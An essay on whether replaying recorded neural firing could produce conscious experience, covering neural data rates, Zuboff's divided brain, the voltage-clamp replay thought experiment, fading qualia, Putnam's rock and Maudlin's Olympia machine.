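Data rates inside the nervous system are much higher than 10 bits per second, but they vary widely. Zheng and Meister estimate that the 6 million cone cells in one eye, which respond to colour and bright light, can transmit 1.6 gigabits per second. The million fibres of the optic nerve carry at most about 100 megabits per second to the brain, so two eyes together send less than the maximum data rate of the cinema film. A single cortical neuron firing a few times a second transmits about 10 bits per second,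 as much as the whole person's behaviour. The data rate of the senses is about 100 million times that of behaviour, a ratio Zheng and Meister call perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

The figure of 10 bits per second measures what a person does with information. It does not show that experience contains only that much, and there is no agreed way to count the bits in an experience. Zheng and Meister do think that people overestimate how much they take in. We feel that we see sharp detail everywhere because we can look at any part of a scene, but our sight is poor a few degrees from the centre. They suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the room. However, guests who fail this test may have seen more than they could remember or put into words. The estimates also leave out dreaming, because its throughput is hard to estimate, though people certainly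 have experiences in dreams.

### Unpacking a compressed recording

The estimate of 1 terabit per second treated each neuron separately. But neurons make one another fire, so a program given the connections between them could predict much of the recording and store only the corrections to its predictions. Text compression works the same way. Storing a letter picked at random from 26 takes nearly 5 bits, but predicting each letter from the preceding text reduces this to about 1.

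The best available predictor of a brain's activity would presumably be a detailed model of that brain. To unpack a file compressed in this way, a computer would repeat three steps for each millisecond:

1. The model takes the recent activity and works out how likely each neuron is to fire next.
2. The computer reads just enough bits from the file to establish which neurons did fire.
3. It sets the model to that state and moves on to the next millisecond.

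A firing with a 90% probability under the model takes about 0.15 bits to store, while one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. If the model predicted everything except the signals from the senses, the file would need roughly 1 gigabit per second, or four times the film's rate. How close anyone could get to that rate depends on how much of the brain's activity is due to chance, which nobody knows.

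Models can already predict neural activity in parts of animal brains. In *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, Weiler describes a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex. Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained it on the neural activity of mice watching action films, and it can predict how the neurons would respond to new videos. It models one region, and Weiler does not suggest that it is conscious.

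For the actor's scene, a full model might not save any space. Zheng and Meister allow 5 bits for the strength of each synapse, or about 50 terabytes for the whole brain. Listing which neuron each synapse leads to takes up to 37 bits more, for a total of roughly 500 terabytes. Without any model, five minutes of her firing times compress to about 37 terabytes. A model this detailed would save space only if the recording ran for more than an hour, or if the player already had the model.

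A brain may have a much shorter description. Zheng and Meister estimate that the genome and everything a person learns in a lifetime come to about 5 gigabytes. In principle, a computer could use that information to simulate the brain's growth. But it would have to simulate the actor's life up to her scene, and it would still lack a record of the chance events that made her brain exactly as it was.

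When a computer unpacks a recording that was compressed with a detailed model, it works out what each neuron is likely to do from what the others have just done, which is most of what a simulation does. Reading a list of firing times, or unpacking a simpler format that stores the gaps between firings, requires no such prediction, even though the resulting recording is identical.

Decompressing the recording is still not quite an ordinary simulation, because the file keeps correcting the model's predictions. If someone changed the state of a few neurons halfway through, those predictions would change, and the computer would misread the rest of the file and produce nonsense. Without the file, the same model would keep running and respond reasonably to the change. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* treats a replayed trace as trivial because it has too few counterfactuals,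 and it also excludes machinery that stays idle during the actual run. The decompressor's model does better on both points, because it contains information about what the neurons would do in other circumstances and the computer uses the model at every step.

Standish reports that the philosopher Colin Klein noted that Olympia is a special case of an oracle machine, a computer that can look up answers it has not worked out, and so may not be the kind of computation that could support consciousness. A player with an uncompressed recording looks up everything, while one with a good model works out most of each state and looks up only the corrections. For a computationalist, the case for experience therefore gets stronger as the file gets smaller, which is the opposite of what the argument from richness implies. Any such experience would occur while the computer was unpacking the file. If an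 engineer unpacked the whole recording on Monday and played it on Tuesday, the computer would only look up states on Tuesday.

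## Playing recorded firing back into a living brain

People who think experience requires living tissue can dismiss a computer that looks up a brain's states simply because it contains no brain cells. A replay in living neurons is harder to dismiss. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff wrote a story about one in 1981, and Gidon, Aru and Larkum later restated it in terms of laboratory techniques.

### Zuboff's divided brain

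In Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981), a disease is rotting a rich young man's body but has spared his nervous system. His scientist friends move his brain to a bath of nutrients and attach a machine that can induce any pattern of firing. They induce patterns that they have learned from paid volunteers go with pleasant situations. He can experience looking down through a hole in the ice on a pond, even though he has no eyes and there is no pond. The friends all believe that the activity of the nervous system determines whether an experience occurs and what it is like. They disagree about whether the activity is the experience or causes it, but this doesn't affect their plans.

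One night a drunken watchman falls into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The brain would take two months to heal, and the friends don't want to wait.

1. They think of joining the broken connections with wires, so that impulses can still cross. The halves would no longer touch.
2. Somebody points out that impulses would take longer to travel along the wires than they did inside the brain, which would garble the pattern. Radio has the same fault. So the friends fit each half with a cartridge that plays in the impulses the other half would have sent, at the right times. Nothing now crosses between the halves, and they can go to laboratories on opposite sides of town.
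3. Each half gets the right impulses whatever the other is doing, so the friends stop running them together. One laboratory may play its half of an experience on a different day.
4. More people want to join in, and the scientists keep dividing the brain to make room for them. Ten centuries later every neuron has its own bath, cartridge and attendant, and the attendants are spread across the galaxy. They have gone back to firing the neurons in the original order, though without asking why the order should matter.

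A colleague called Cassander objects throughout. He grants that the friends can produce the right firing even when the halves don't touch, don't affect each other and don't run at the same time. But he wonders whether contact, mutual influence or simultaneity is essential to the experience itself, and not only a normal means of producing the firing. The others reply that a hemisphere receives the same impulses from a cartridge as it would from the other hemisphere, so nothing in it could register the change. They add that if someone attached a mouth, it would report the same enjoyment.

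The project ends when two attendants, both called Spoilar, take this reasoning further. One considers lending his neuron to a neighbour whose bath has broken, since both neurons are of the same type and their positions don't matter. He then sees that one neuron of each type could stand in for all the others. A neuron can't register how often or in what order it has fired, so a single firing of each type would be enough for every possible experience. Neurons of every type fire in ordinary heads all the time. The other Spoilar, watching the attendants bend over their baths after an attack by vandals, realises that their own brains already contain all the firing the next experience needs.

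Zuboff argues that if so little activity is enough for any experience, a person's experiences are no evidence that he has a brain of the kind physiologists describe. But physiology was the reason for believing that neural activity determines experience. The belief therefore undermines itself unless we keep some of Cassander's conditions, and the story does not settle which ones.

The friends' question about what the brain would know is weaker than they think. It shows only that the young man could not notice or report the loss of a condition, and someone who stops having experiences under an anaesthetic doesn't notice that either. Anyone who relies on the question also has to stop treating the order of firing as a condition, as the first Spoilar does.

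The cartridges are the natural point at which to object to the story. Wires would still let each half of the brain affect the other, but the cartridges do not. At first they replace only the impulses that crossed the cut, and the neurons within each half still make one another fire. Each further division increases the share of impulses that come from a recording. If it matters to the young man's experience that neurons affect one another, his experience must fade or stop somewhere between the first cut and the last, but no particular cut stands out as the point where that happens.

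### The modern version

In their 2022 thought experiment, Gidon and colleagues skip the gradual division and have the recording take control of every neuron at once, while the brain is still whole. They start from the hypothesis that neurons firing causes consciousness and ask the reader to accept or reject it after each operation on the participant.

First they record every action potential in her brain while she reports seeing the green light. They chose a dull task to keep emotion and free will out of the discussion, but say that watching a film would lead to the same conclusions.

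The replay uses a voltage clamp, a standard laboratory instrument. An electrode measures the voltage across a neuron's membrane, and an amplifier compares it with a target, called the command voltage. If the two differ, the amplifier injects current until they match. The target can be the record of an earlier action potential. In the thought experiment, every neuron in the participant's brain has a clamp whose target is that neuron's own record.

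Suppose that during the recording, neuron *a* fires at time T₁ and its pulse makes neuron *b* fire at T₂. During the replay, both fire at the same times, and the pulse from *a* still travels down its axon. But *b* would now fire at T₂ even if the pulse never arrived. The amplifier would also cancel any stray input that pushed *b* towards firing early, so no neuron can make another depart from the recording.

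The record controls the participant's hand too, so she is certain to press the button either way:

P(press | she sees green) = P(press | she sees nothing) = 1

An observation that is equally likely either way supports neither answer.

Gidon and colleagues next block her synapses. They suppose that she has light-sensitive receptors in place of the normal ones. When light shines on them, the sending neuron still releases its chemicals and these still bind to the receptors, but the receptors' channels stay shut, so the receiving neuron gets no signal. This would normally disrupt the brain's firing, but the clamps make every neuron repeat its recorded activity. Because the connections to the spinal cord stay open, she presses the button again.

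Finally, a surgeon cuts the visual cortex free and then takes it out of her head, while the replay continues in both the visual cortex and the rest of her brain. Surgeons already remove part of the temporal cortex to treat some cases of epilepsy, and many neurons in the removed tissue can survive in a laboratory for a couple of days. If she still sees green after this operation, it is hard to see why further cuts should matter, and enough of them would produce Zuboff's scattered neurons.

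| Operation | What "she sees nothing" implies | What "she still sees green" implies |
|---|---|---|
| Replay in the whole brain | The same firing can occur with and without experience | It doesn't matter what makes the neurons fire |
| Block every synapse | Something at the synapses matters, apart from its effect on firing | Neurons need not be able to signal to one another |
| Cut the visual cortex free but leave it in place | A scalpel can end an experience that survived the loss of every synapse | Experience does not need a physically connected brain |
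| Remove the visual cortex | Distance matters, so perhaps the size of a brain does too | A scattered brain can be conscious |

The first answer largely determines the later ones, because none of the later operations changes the firing. Gidon and colleagues point out that an answer of "nothing" immediately challenges a widely held intuition in neuroscience. Even if that answer is right, firing could still be necessary for consciousness, just as a fire needs oxygen but oxygen alone does not start one.

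A later preprint, *The Neural Replay Thought Experiment*, varies the physical form of the replay further and considers intelligence as well as consciousness. It gives arguments that each would disappear, along with counter-arguments, and finds no easy place to stop. Assumptions that look straightforward often have consequences that few people would accept.

### What the clamp does to a neuron

Experiments on squid support the idea that a forced pulse works like a natural one. Squid have a synapse so large that researchers can put electrodes on both sides of it. Llinás, Sugimori and Simon (1982), in *Transmission by presynaptic spike-like depolarization in the squid giant synapse*, made the sending side follow the waveform of a normal action potential. The signal that crossed the synapse was virtually indistinguishable from the one a natural pulse produced. They were mainly studying the calcium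 current that a pulse triggers in the sending cell, and found that it flows as the pulse is falling.

The squid experiment is good evidence that a clamp can make a neuron send a normal signal. But the receiving cell was free to respond, whereas in the whole-brain replay the receiving cell is clamped too. So the experiment supports the claim that a replay could reproduce the brain's signals, but it isn't evidence either way about whether those signals would be enough for experience when no neuron's firing depends on them.

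In their 2025 paper, Gidon and colleagues distinguished two ways of forcing a neuron to follow a record. An apparatus can overwrite the neuron's voltage regardless of what the neuron is doing, or a voltage clamp can measure the voltage and supply only the difference between it and the recorded value. Their simulated visual system had two input nodes. Green light turned on both, and red light turned on one. They recorded the response to green light and replayed it under different lighting. In the dark, the clamp supplied exactly the current that the input nodes had supplied during the recording. Under red light, it supplied only what was missing. Under green light, it supplied nothing, and the neurons made one another fire as they had the first time.

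This result complicates the 2022 experiment. When every neuron in the participant's brain fires as before, each also receives the same signals from the others as before. A voltage clamp would then only need to replace the missing signals from her eyes and correct for chance disturbances, because most of the input that brings each neuron to its threshold would still come from other neurons. Once the synapses are blocked, the clamp has to supply all of that input.

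So there is a principled reason for saying that she sees green until someone blocks her synapses, but not afterwards. While the clamp supplies no current, her neurons still produce the firing themselves, just as a climber on a safety rope is still climbing while the rope takes none of her weight. The largest group of voters in Anna Schapiro's poll, about 42%, seem to have drawn the line at the blocking of the synapses, whatever their reasons. People who think experience depends on what the neurons could have done otherwise can't give this answer, because the clamp rules out every alternative even when it supplies no current.

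Living cells also produce noise that no apparatus could repeat molecule by molecule. Gidon and colleagues reply that the clamp would only have to cancel the new noise's effect on each neuron's voltage and restore the effect of the original noise.

### Hearts and conversations

Gidon and colleagues ask why replay should fail for a brain when it would work for a heart or a stomach. Pacemakers already make hearts beat on an outside signal, and the blood flows. But a healthy heart also speeds up when a person climbs stairs, while a heart under replay would keep pumping at the recorded rate whatever the person did. The comparison therefore helps only if experience is more like pumping than like adjusting to what the body needs.

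Replaying some activities does not reproduce them. If two loudspeakers each play one side of an old conversation, the sounds come in the right order, but neither loudspeaker is answering the other. Gidon and colleagues allow that cause and effect among the parts may be necessary only for the brain and consciousness. But a conversation requires it too, so the brain would not be a strange exception.

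Gidon and colleagues also compare the replay with a simulated brain. Critics of simulation say that a computer just manipulates symbols that have meaning only for the people who interpret them. According to Gidon and colleagues, this objection doesn't apply to replayed firing, because it is an identical copy of firing that had meaning for the brain. But perhaps the original firing stood for green because a green light was producing it, or because of what the participant could then do in response. A copy produced in the dark, in a brain that can do only one thing, might not keep that meaning.

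### Whether firing was ever the whole cause

One reply to the experiment is that firing is only part of the cause of experience, so replaying it shouldn't be expected to be enough. Blocking the synapses isolates the neurons, but it also stops charged particles from flowing into their dendrites, the branches that receive signals. This removes much of the electrical activity that goes on between firings, and an electrode at the cell body doesn't restore it. Gidon and his co-authors have a theory that links consciousness to signals in the dendrites of certain cortical cells, and they acknowledge that their electrode bypasses the place that theory treats as critical.

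A fuller recording could include these processes, though some might be impossible to record in practice. The more the replay includes, the less likely it is to omit something needed for experience, and the more the dispute depends on whether the parts must affect one another.

An online essay, *A falsifiable causal argument for substrate independence*, defends the view that the timing of firing is enough. It has two premises:

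1. Conscious experience has some influence on behaviour, including what people say about their experiences.
2. Everything in the brain that influences behaviour does so by affecting which neurons fire and when.

Other processes, such as those in glia or electric fields, can then affect behaviour only through the firing they help to cause. Different combinations of these processes can lead to the same firing, and no report could reveal which combination had occurred. The essay concludes that the pattern of firing is sufficient for every aspect of experience that could affect behaviour.

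That conclusion does not follow. Everything a caller says reaches the listener through the current in a telephone line, but an answering machine can produce exactly the same current with nobody speaking. The current is enough to produce the sound, whether or not there is a caller. Likewise, the firing could be enough to produce the button press while the experience depends on what caused the firing. The first premise may even count against experience during a replay, because if the apparatus fixes everything the participant does, her experience has nothing left to influence.

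### An episode that leaves no memory

SelfAwarePatterns applies Daniel Dennett's question "And then what happens?" to the replay. On its account, being conscious of something includes recognising it from past learning and remembering it afterwards. The brain is thought to store memories in the strengths of its synapses, so a participant whose synapses are blocked could neither use old memories nor form new ones. Afterwards she would seem to have blacked out, perhaps like someone who has had a seizure. SelfAwarePatterns asks in what sense something that cannot change her is an experience.

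The objection is weaker while her synapses are working. The timing of firing on the two sides of a synapse can strengthen or weaken it, so the replay might leave much the same trace as the original episode. That trace would not prove that she had seen anything. A commenter on the post first counted a lasting change in the neurons as a sign of consciousness, then withdrew that view because the procedure seemed more like implanting a false memory.

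Forgetting is also weak evidence that there was no experience. Some sedatives leave patients able to answer questions and complain of pain, but unable to remember any of it the next day. Few people would conclude that those patients felt nothing. Another commenter noted that the 30 seconds in Schapiro's version are long enough for one thing to follow another within the replay.

The point about recognition is harder to answer. If seeing green involves using what one has learned about colours, blocked synapses interfere with the experience itself, not only the memory of it. A defender of the replay would say that the recording already contains the firing that recognition produced. But we would still have to ask whether that firing is enough when the learning no longer causes it.

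### Replacing neurons instead of replaying them

The replay keeps the living cells but removes their control over one another. An older thought experiment does the opposite. In *The 'causal power' of machines*, a reply to John Searle, Pylyshyn (1980) imagined replacing a brain's cells, a few at a time, with microchips that do exactly what the cells did. If Searle was right that a machine needs more than the right program, the person would keep talking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn offered this as a reason to doubt Searle.

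Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, used the gradual replacement of neurons with silicon chips to argue that a system's organisation fully determines its experience. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2024) sets out the argument with a character called Dave, who is watching a loud, colourful basketball game, and another called Robot, who has a chip in place of each of Dave's neurons. Each chip responds to its inputs just as the neuron did. Suppose Robot has no experience. A long series of people links Dave to Robot, each with one more chip than the last, so experience must disappear somewhere along the series.

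If consciousness disappears suddenly, a single chip makes the difference between rich experience and none. Chalmers rejects this because such a break would be arbitrary and unlike anything else in the laws of nature. If consciousness fades, then Joe, who is partway between Dave and Robot, sees tepid pink where Dave sees bright red, and hears a distant rumble where Dave hears a roaring crowd. But Joe's chips do what Dave's neurons do, so Joe says that the colours are dazzling and seems to believe it. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational being whose brain is working properly could be so wrong about his own experience. He concludes that Robot must be conscious.

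Mogensen reports Ned Block's objection that it is natural to say Joe's brain is not functioning properly, since his introspection is going wrong. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, criticises a companion argument meant to show that Robot's experience would also be the same as Dave's. In that argument, a switch moves a person back and forth between a neural circuit and a silicon one, and Chalmers thinks it absurd that her experience could change each time without her noticing. Schwitzgebel replies that introspection could well miss a real difference if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals from the back.

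Mogensen's own answer is that there may be no fact about where experience ends. If Dave's experience is a particular pattern of activity across brain tissue, then as chips replace neurons, it becomes less and less clear whether the pattern is still one of brain activity. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's experience, and he definitely has no other, so he doesn't have a faded experience. The series has no point where one person definitely has Dave's experience and the next definitely lacks it. This answer requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, think are impossible. It also requires experience to depend on a pattern across the brain as a whole, which Mogensen considers the weakest part of his reply.

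### From one neuron to all of them

A similar series runs from a normal brain to a full replay. Suppose that the apparatus overwrites the voltage of a fraction *f* of the participant's neurons, chosen at random, and leaves the rest free. Suppose also that the free neurons happen to fire as they did before, though in a real brain noise would soon prevent this. A connection can then affect firing only if the receiving neuron is free, so the share of connections that can still do so is

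1 − *f*

For influence to travel all the way round a loop of ten neurons, all ten must be free. The share of such loops that still work is about

(1 − *f*)¹⁰

| Neurons under replay | Connections that can still affect firing | Ten-neuron loops that still work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All but about 1,200 of 100 trillion | Nearly all |
| 1 per cent (860 million) | 99% | 90% |
| Half (43 billion) | 50% | 0.1% |
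| All 86 billion | None | None |

Controlling one neuron is routine in laboratories, and it would be very surprising if it ended anyone's experience. When 1 per cent of neurons are controlled, nearly all the connections and most of the loops still work. When half are controlled, almost all the loops have stopped, though half of the connections can still affect firing. These figures measure routes of influence, not amounts of experience. But if experience needs influence to travel round loops, most of it could be gone long before every neuron is controlled.

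Chalmers's argument does not rule out such a decline. He objected to fading because Joe's chips kept all the abilities of the neurons they replaced. Neurons under replay can no longer respond, so a person with half her neurons under replay is not functioning properly, even if she behaves normally for five minutes. One can therefore consistently hold that replaying every neuron would end her experience, even though replacing every neuron with a chip would preserve it.

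It also matters which neurons the apparatus controls. Suppose it controls only those in the participant's visual cortex. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as during the recording and judges in its usual way that there is a green light. If she sees nothing because her visual neurons no longer affect one another, then she is as wrong about her experience as Joe, though the parts of her brain that make the judgement are working normally. Schwitzgebel could accept this, but someone who shares Chalmers's intuition would more naturally say that she sees green.

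On that view, the neurons in the visual cortex don't have to affect one another, as long as their signals reach a brain that can respond to them. A full replay leaves no such brain. The series still has to end somewhere as the apparatus takes over the areas that interpret the signals, and a sudden end would be as arbitrary as it was for Joe. Mogensen's approach could apply here too. It may be indeterminate whether what remains is a working brain, and so whether she still sees anything.

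### Artificial sight and animal pain

Visual prostheses are already a small step along this series. Gidon and colleagues point out that if experience depends on neurons affecting one another, a prosthesis can usefully control only so much of the brain. Adding electrodes to sharpen a blind patient's sight might then reduce the experience instead, because the controlled neurons could no longer influence one another. Today's implants are probably far from that limit, since they control few neurons precisely and add to the brain's own activity without overriding it.

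Gidon and colleagues suggest that prostheses may provide clues about replay, since the patient can still tell us what he sees, unlike the participant in the full replay. But his report comes from the free part of his brain. If the electrodes produced perfect signals, he would report perfect sight whether or not his experience had faded. He would report poor sight if the signals were poor, but the poor signals would be enough to explain that. Either way, it would be difficult to tell whether the limit exists.

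Researchers who study the circuits for agonising pain might one day replay the activity of an animal's whole brain. If firing is enough for experience, the animal would be in agony during each replay, and the experiment would be unacceptable without proper safeguards for its welfare. If experience also requires neurons to affect one another, the animal would feel nothing, as if under a complete anaesthetic, while its brain stayed active for study. The animal would writhe and cry out in both cases, just as the participant presses her button in both.

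That exemption doesn't apply to experiments that reactivate a limited group of cells, because most of the animal's brain can still respond. Uncertainty about a full replay is a reason for caution, because wrongly assuming that the brain feels nothing would mean repeated agony, while the opposite mistake would mean only some unnecessary precautions. Researchers would also need to record real agony before they could replay it, unless they could compose the firing pattern themselves.

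## Whether it matters what the machine would have done

During a full replay, the participant's neurons do everything they did during the recording, but they can no longer do anything else. Computationalists can cite this to deny that her experience comes back, since a machine may pass through all the states of a computation without performing it.

### One run and the rules behind it

Standish's two programs show how this can happen. One combines registers *x* and *y* with "and", the other with "or". Suppose both registers hold 1, so both programs write 1. An engineer records the run and builds a third device, which writes 1 only because the recording contains a 1.

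| *x* | *y* | "And" writes | "Or" writes | The replay writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the case in the last row happened, and the three devices give the same output for it. Two registers can hold four combinations of values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for combining them. Eight of these give 1 when both registers hold 1, and the record of the run fits all eight. The replay follows the one that gives 1 whatever the registers hold.

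A longer recording rules out more of the possible rules for how a neuron responds to its inputs, but many remain. A simplified neuron with ten inputs, each on or off, can receive 1,024 combinations. If only 24 of them occur during the recording, it doesn't show whether the neuron would fire for the other 1,000, so 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different rules fit the recording. Real neurons have more than a thousand inputs on average, so we can learn little from five minutes of firing times about what the actor's neurons would have done in other circumstances.

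Physical supervenience implies that two machines that go through the same sequence of physical states have the same experience, even if they follow different rules. Standish notes that the computationalist's own principle is weaker. It guarantees the same experience only if the machines would also have behaved the same way in situations that never arose. If they would not have, the principle doesn't settle whether their experiences differ.

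### Rocks and walls

Someone could reply that only the sequence of states matters for experience. The trouble is that such sequences are far too easy to find. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object goes through the states of any machine of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

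1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it.
2. Call the states it passes through in the first minute s₁, those in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇.
3. Choose a machine, such as one that alternates between two states, A and B.
4. Let A stand for "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B for "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through ABABABA, just as the machine does.

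The same method works for the actor. Her scene lasts 300,000 milliseconds. If we label the rock's state in each millisecond with the state of her brain in the corresponding millisecond, the rock goes through every state in her neural recording. So if going through the states were enough to produce her experience, the rock would have it, and with other labels it would have everyone else's too. Putnam concluded that computation could not be the basis of a theory of mind.

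John Searle similarly claimed that his wall is running the word processor WordStar under a suitable interpretation. He inferred that whether something computes depends on who is interpreting it. But Chrisley (1995) points out that Searle himself admitted this result could be avoided by building causes and counterfactuals into the notion of computation.

Chalmers's account of implementation, the relation between an abstract computation and a physical system that carries it out, takes into account what the system would have done. The system's physical states must correspond to the computation's states. Whenever the rules lead from one state to another, being in a physical state that corresponds to the first must cause the system to enter one that corresponds to the second. This must hold however the system got into the first state, and even for steps that never come up.

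The rock meets neither requirement. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that has no label. Putnam's method also assigns no states to the parts of a program that a particular run doesn't use. He matched only the states that a machine goes through on one occasion, which Chalmers calls a trace.

Chalmers then shows that adding a requirement about what the system would have done is not enough if the computation has no input and its states have no parts. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes each step reliable, and the dial's unused settings supply states for the parts of the program that did not run. With suitable labels, any such object implements every computation of this simple kind, and most objects contain something that could serve as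 a clock and a dial.

He solves this by requiring the right parts as well as the right states. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of components, and the rules specify how each component's next value depends on the others. Every component must have its own region of the physical system. For a brain, there might be one component per neuron, so changing one neuron would have to change others later, as the rules require. A rock whose states we have labelled as wholes has no region that corresponds to any particular neuron.

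An object could still pass this test if each of its parts kept a record of everything that every part had done. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. With 86 billion parts, they would need more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe by the eighth step. Chalmers thinks that such an object would not really be performing the computation, but he admits that his definition does not exclude it and leaves fixing the definition to others.

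### What the definition implies for the two recordings

Chalmers remarks that a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he does, but would not be a cognitive system, because cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way. This applies to both the film and the neural recording, since the player performs only the trivial computation of stepping through a list.

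The definition does not exclude people who are paralysed, blind and deaf. If something stimulated such a person's optic nerve or visual cortex, the rest of the brain would respond. Even without any outside input, if any one neuron had behaved differently, others would have too.

Computationalism is only the claim that the right computation is enough for consciousness, so something else, such as living tissue, could also be enough. To conclude that a replay has no experience, a computationalist must also claim that consciousness requires a nontrivial computation.

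Chalmers acknowledged in a note that Maudlin had raised a difficulty for any view that makes experience depend on counterfactuals, and that it needed a full treatment. This difficulty is separate from Putnam's. Klein explains in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin assumes suitable counterfactual conditions prevent rocks from computing everything, and then asks what those conditions imply.

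### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin argues that three claims cannot all be true:

1. **Supervenience.** The same physical activity brings the same experience. So adding or removing an object that has no causal contact with a system makes no difference to that system's experience.
2. **Sufficiency.** For each kind of experience, there is a program and an input such that any machine running that program on that input has the experience.
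3. **Necessity.** A system has experience only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.

He asks, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?" His argument does not rely on the oddness of machines made from pipes or beer cans. He finds it incomprehensible that pulses of water could produce a toothache, but just as incomprehensible that pulses in neurons do.

The machines in his argument are Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that visits one square at a time. For each combination of internal state and symbol, a table of rules determines what the head writes, where it moves and which state the machine enters next.

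Klara is a Turing machine with a program that, according to computationalism, produces an experience such as a toothache. Maudlin pictures it as clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where full means 1 and empty means 0. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it and writes by filling or draining it.

From Klara, Maudlin builds a second machine, Olympia:

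1. He finds out the order in which Klara visits the troughs on one particular input, then rearranges them in that order. If Klara goes back to a trough, he puts another one at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same value. Klara gets a map of the changes and still works.
2. He builds an arm that travels along the row from left to right. Where Klara would have drained a trough, the arm strikes a rod that pulls the plug. Where Klara would have filled one, a hose on the arm fills it. Elsewhere, barriers keep the water out.
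3. He fits each trough with a float, which a latch holds at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. The arm releases the latch as it passes. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays where it is.
4. Beside each trough he places a copy of Klara, stopped at the point it would have reached by then. A block of wood between its gears keeps it still, and a chain connects the block to the float. If the water is not at the expected level, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that Klara takes over while the arm shuts down. One further copy is ready to carry on when the arm reaches the end.

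After the second step, Maudlin's machine can only replay. Its arm treats the troughs the same way whatever they contain, so by the necessity claim the machine has no experience. The last two steps add the missing counterfactuals, so that the whole machine would do what Klara would do with any input. The arm's position over a trough now counts as the state Klara would be in at that point. Olympia is therefore running Klara's program, and by the sufficiency claim it has the toothache.

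Olympia would be very large. If Klara took just one step for each millisecond of the actor's scene, Olympia would need about 300,000 copies of Klara. But on the original input, only the arm moves. The copies and the floats stay still, and the chains hang slack.

### Parts that never move

The physical activity on this run is the same with or without the copies. But computationalism implies that Olympia has a toothache when the copies are connected and feels nothing when they aren't, which contradicts the supervenience claim. As Standish summarizes it, a simple switch that connected the motionless copies could turn consciousness on and off.

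Removing 300,000 huge machines might seem a large physical change, so Maudlin offers two smaller ones. In the first, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, without letting it touch anything. If the wooden block ever came out, the gears would jam against the metal. The counterfactuals are now false, so the toothache should vanish. In the second, the chains slowly rust while Olympia runs repeatedly on the same input, until they are so weak that they would snap before pulling out a block. On the next run Olympia should feel nothing, although no chain has moved.

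Klein's chapter gives the example of xenon, a chemically inert gas that can take away consciousness at high concentrations. But xenon has to get into the brain to do this, and presumably it affects what the cells there are doing, whereas the metal in Olympia affects nothing.

A computationalist might insist that if a change to a machine alters what it would have done, it must also alter the machine's actual activity. Maudlin responds with an example borrowed from Kevin Kelly. If some pins that the ball never comes near are removed from a pinball machine, the ball takes the same path as before, and a physicist would explain that path in the same way. Yet a harder push would now send the ball somewhere different from where it would have gone with the pins in place.

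Maudlin also applies the argument to a neural recording. Suppose researchers record every neuron in someone's brain on two occasions and find the same firing. They would naturally infer that the person had the same experience both times. But suppose one synapse, which played no part in the activity either time, had broken in between. Some counterfactuals about the brain are now different, so a strict computationalist has to allow that the person may have felt nothing on the second occasion. This is hard to believe, especially since brains gain and lose synapses all the time.

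The same construction raises a problem for intelligence and understanding. Olympia could solve a problem intelligently without the pieces of metal and stupidly with them, even though it wrote out the same answer in the same way. Maudlin accepts that intelligence is more like a capacity than a toothache is, but he thinks solving a particular problem intelligently still happens at a particular time.

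Maudlin rejects the sufficiency claim, at least for programs. His argument does not rule out consciousness in a brain of silicon chips or water pipes, since its parts would act on one another as neurons do. He thinks a computationalist can easily dismiss Zuboff's scattered brain, because once cartridges control the neurons, it is no longer true that neuron B would have stayed silent if neuron A had. Olympia is harder to dismiss because it makes such statements true again, using parts that do nothing. Maudlin compares each stopped Klara to a single frame of a film, and the moving arm to the light of the projector.

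### Whether Olympia really runs the program

Eric Barnes, in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), denied that Olympia performs Klara's computation at all. He argued that in a genuine computation the input must be an active cause of what the machine does, and in Olympia it is not. When Klara finds a full trough, the water helps determine its next step, whereas Olympia's arm would have taken the same step if the trough had been dry. So all three of Maudlin's claims can be true together, and the mistake is to count Olympia as a case of the second.

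Maudlin's defenders could point out that the water has some effect, because a full trough holds its float up when the latch opens. If the float fell, a Klara would start and the arm would stop. But the water only lets the arm keep moving, as a passenger lets a train keep moving by leaving the emergency brake alone. Barnes's word "active" seems to mark the difference between allowing motion in this way and producing it, as the train's engine does.

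On his condition, Olympia lacks the toothache with or without the copies. The full replay also fails the condition, because the record makes the neurons fire. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* has a rule against counting idle machinery. Under that rule, Olympia would also lack the toothache, because only the arm would count.

Colin Klein replies in *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015) that Olympia does compute, but as an oracle machine, or O-machine. Klein identifies a machine's basic operations by asking where someone could intervene to change what it does. By this test, Olympia's operations are not those of a Turing machine, so it does not threaten a theory about Turing machines and their equivalents.

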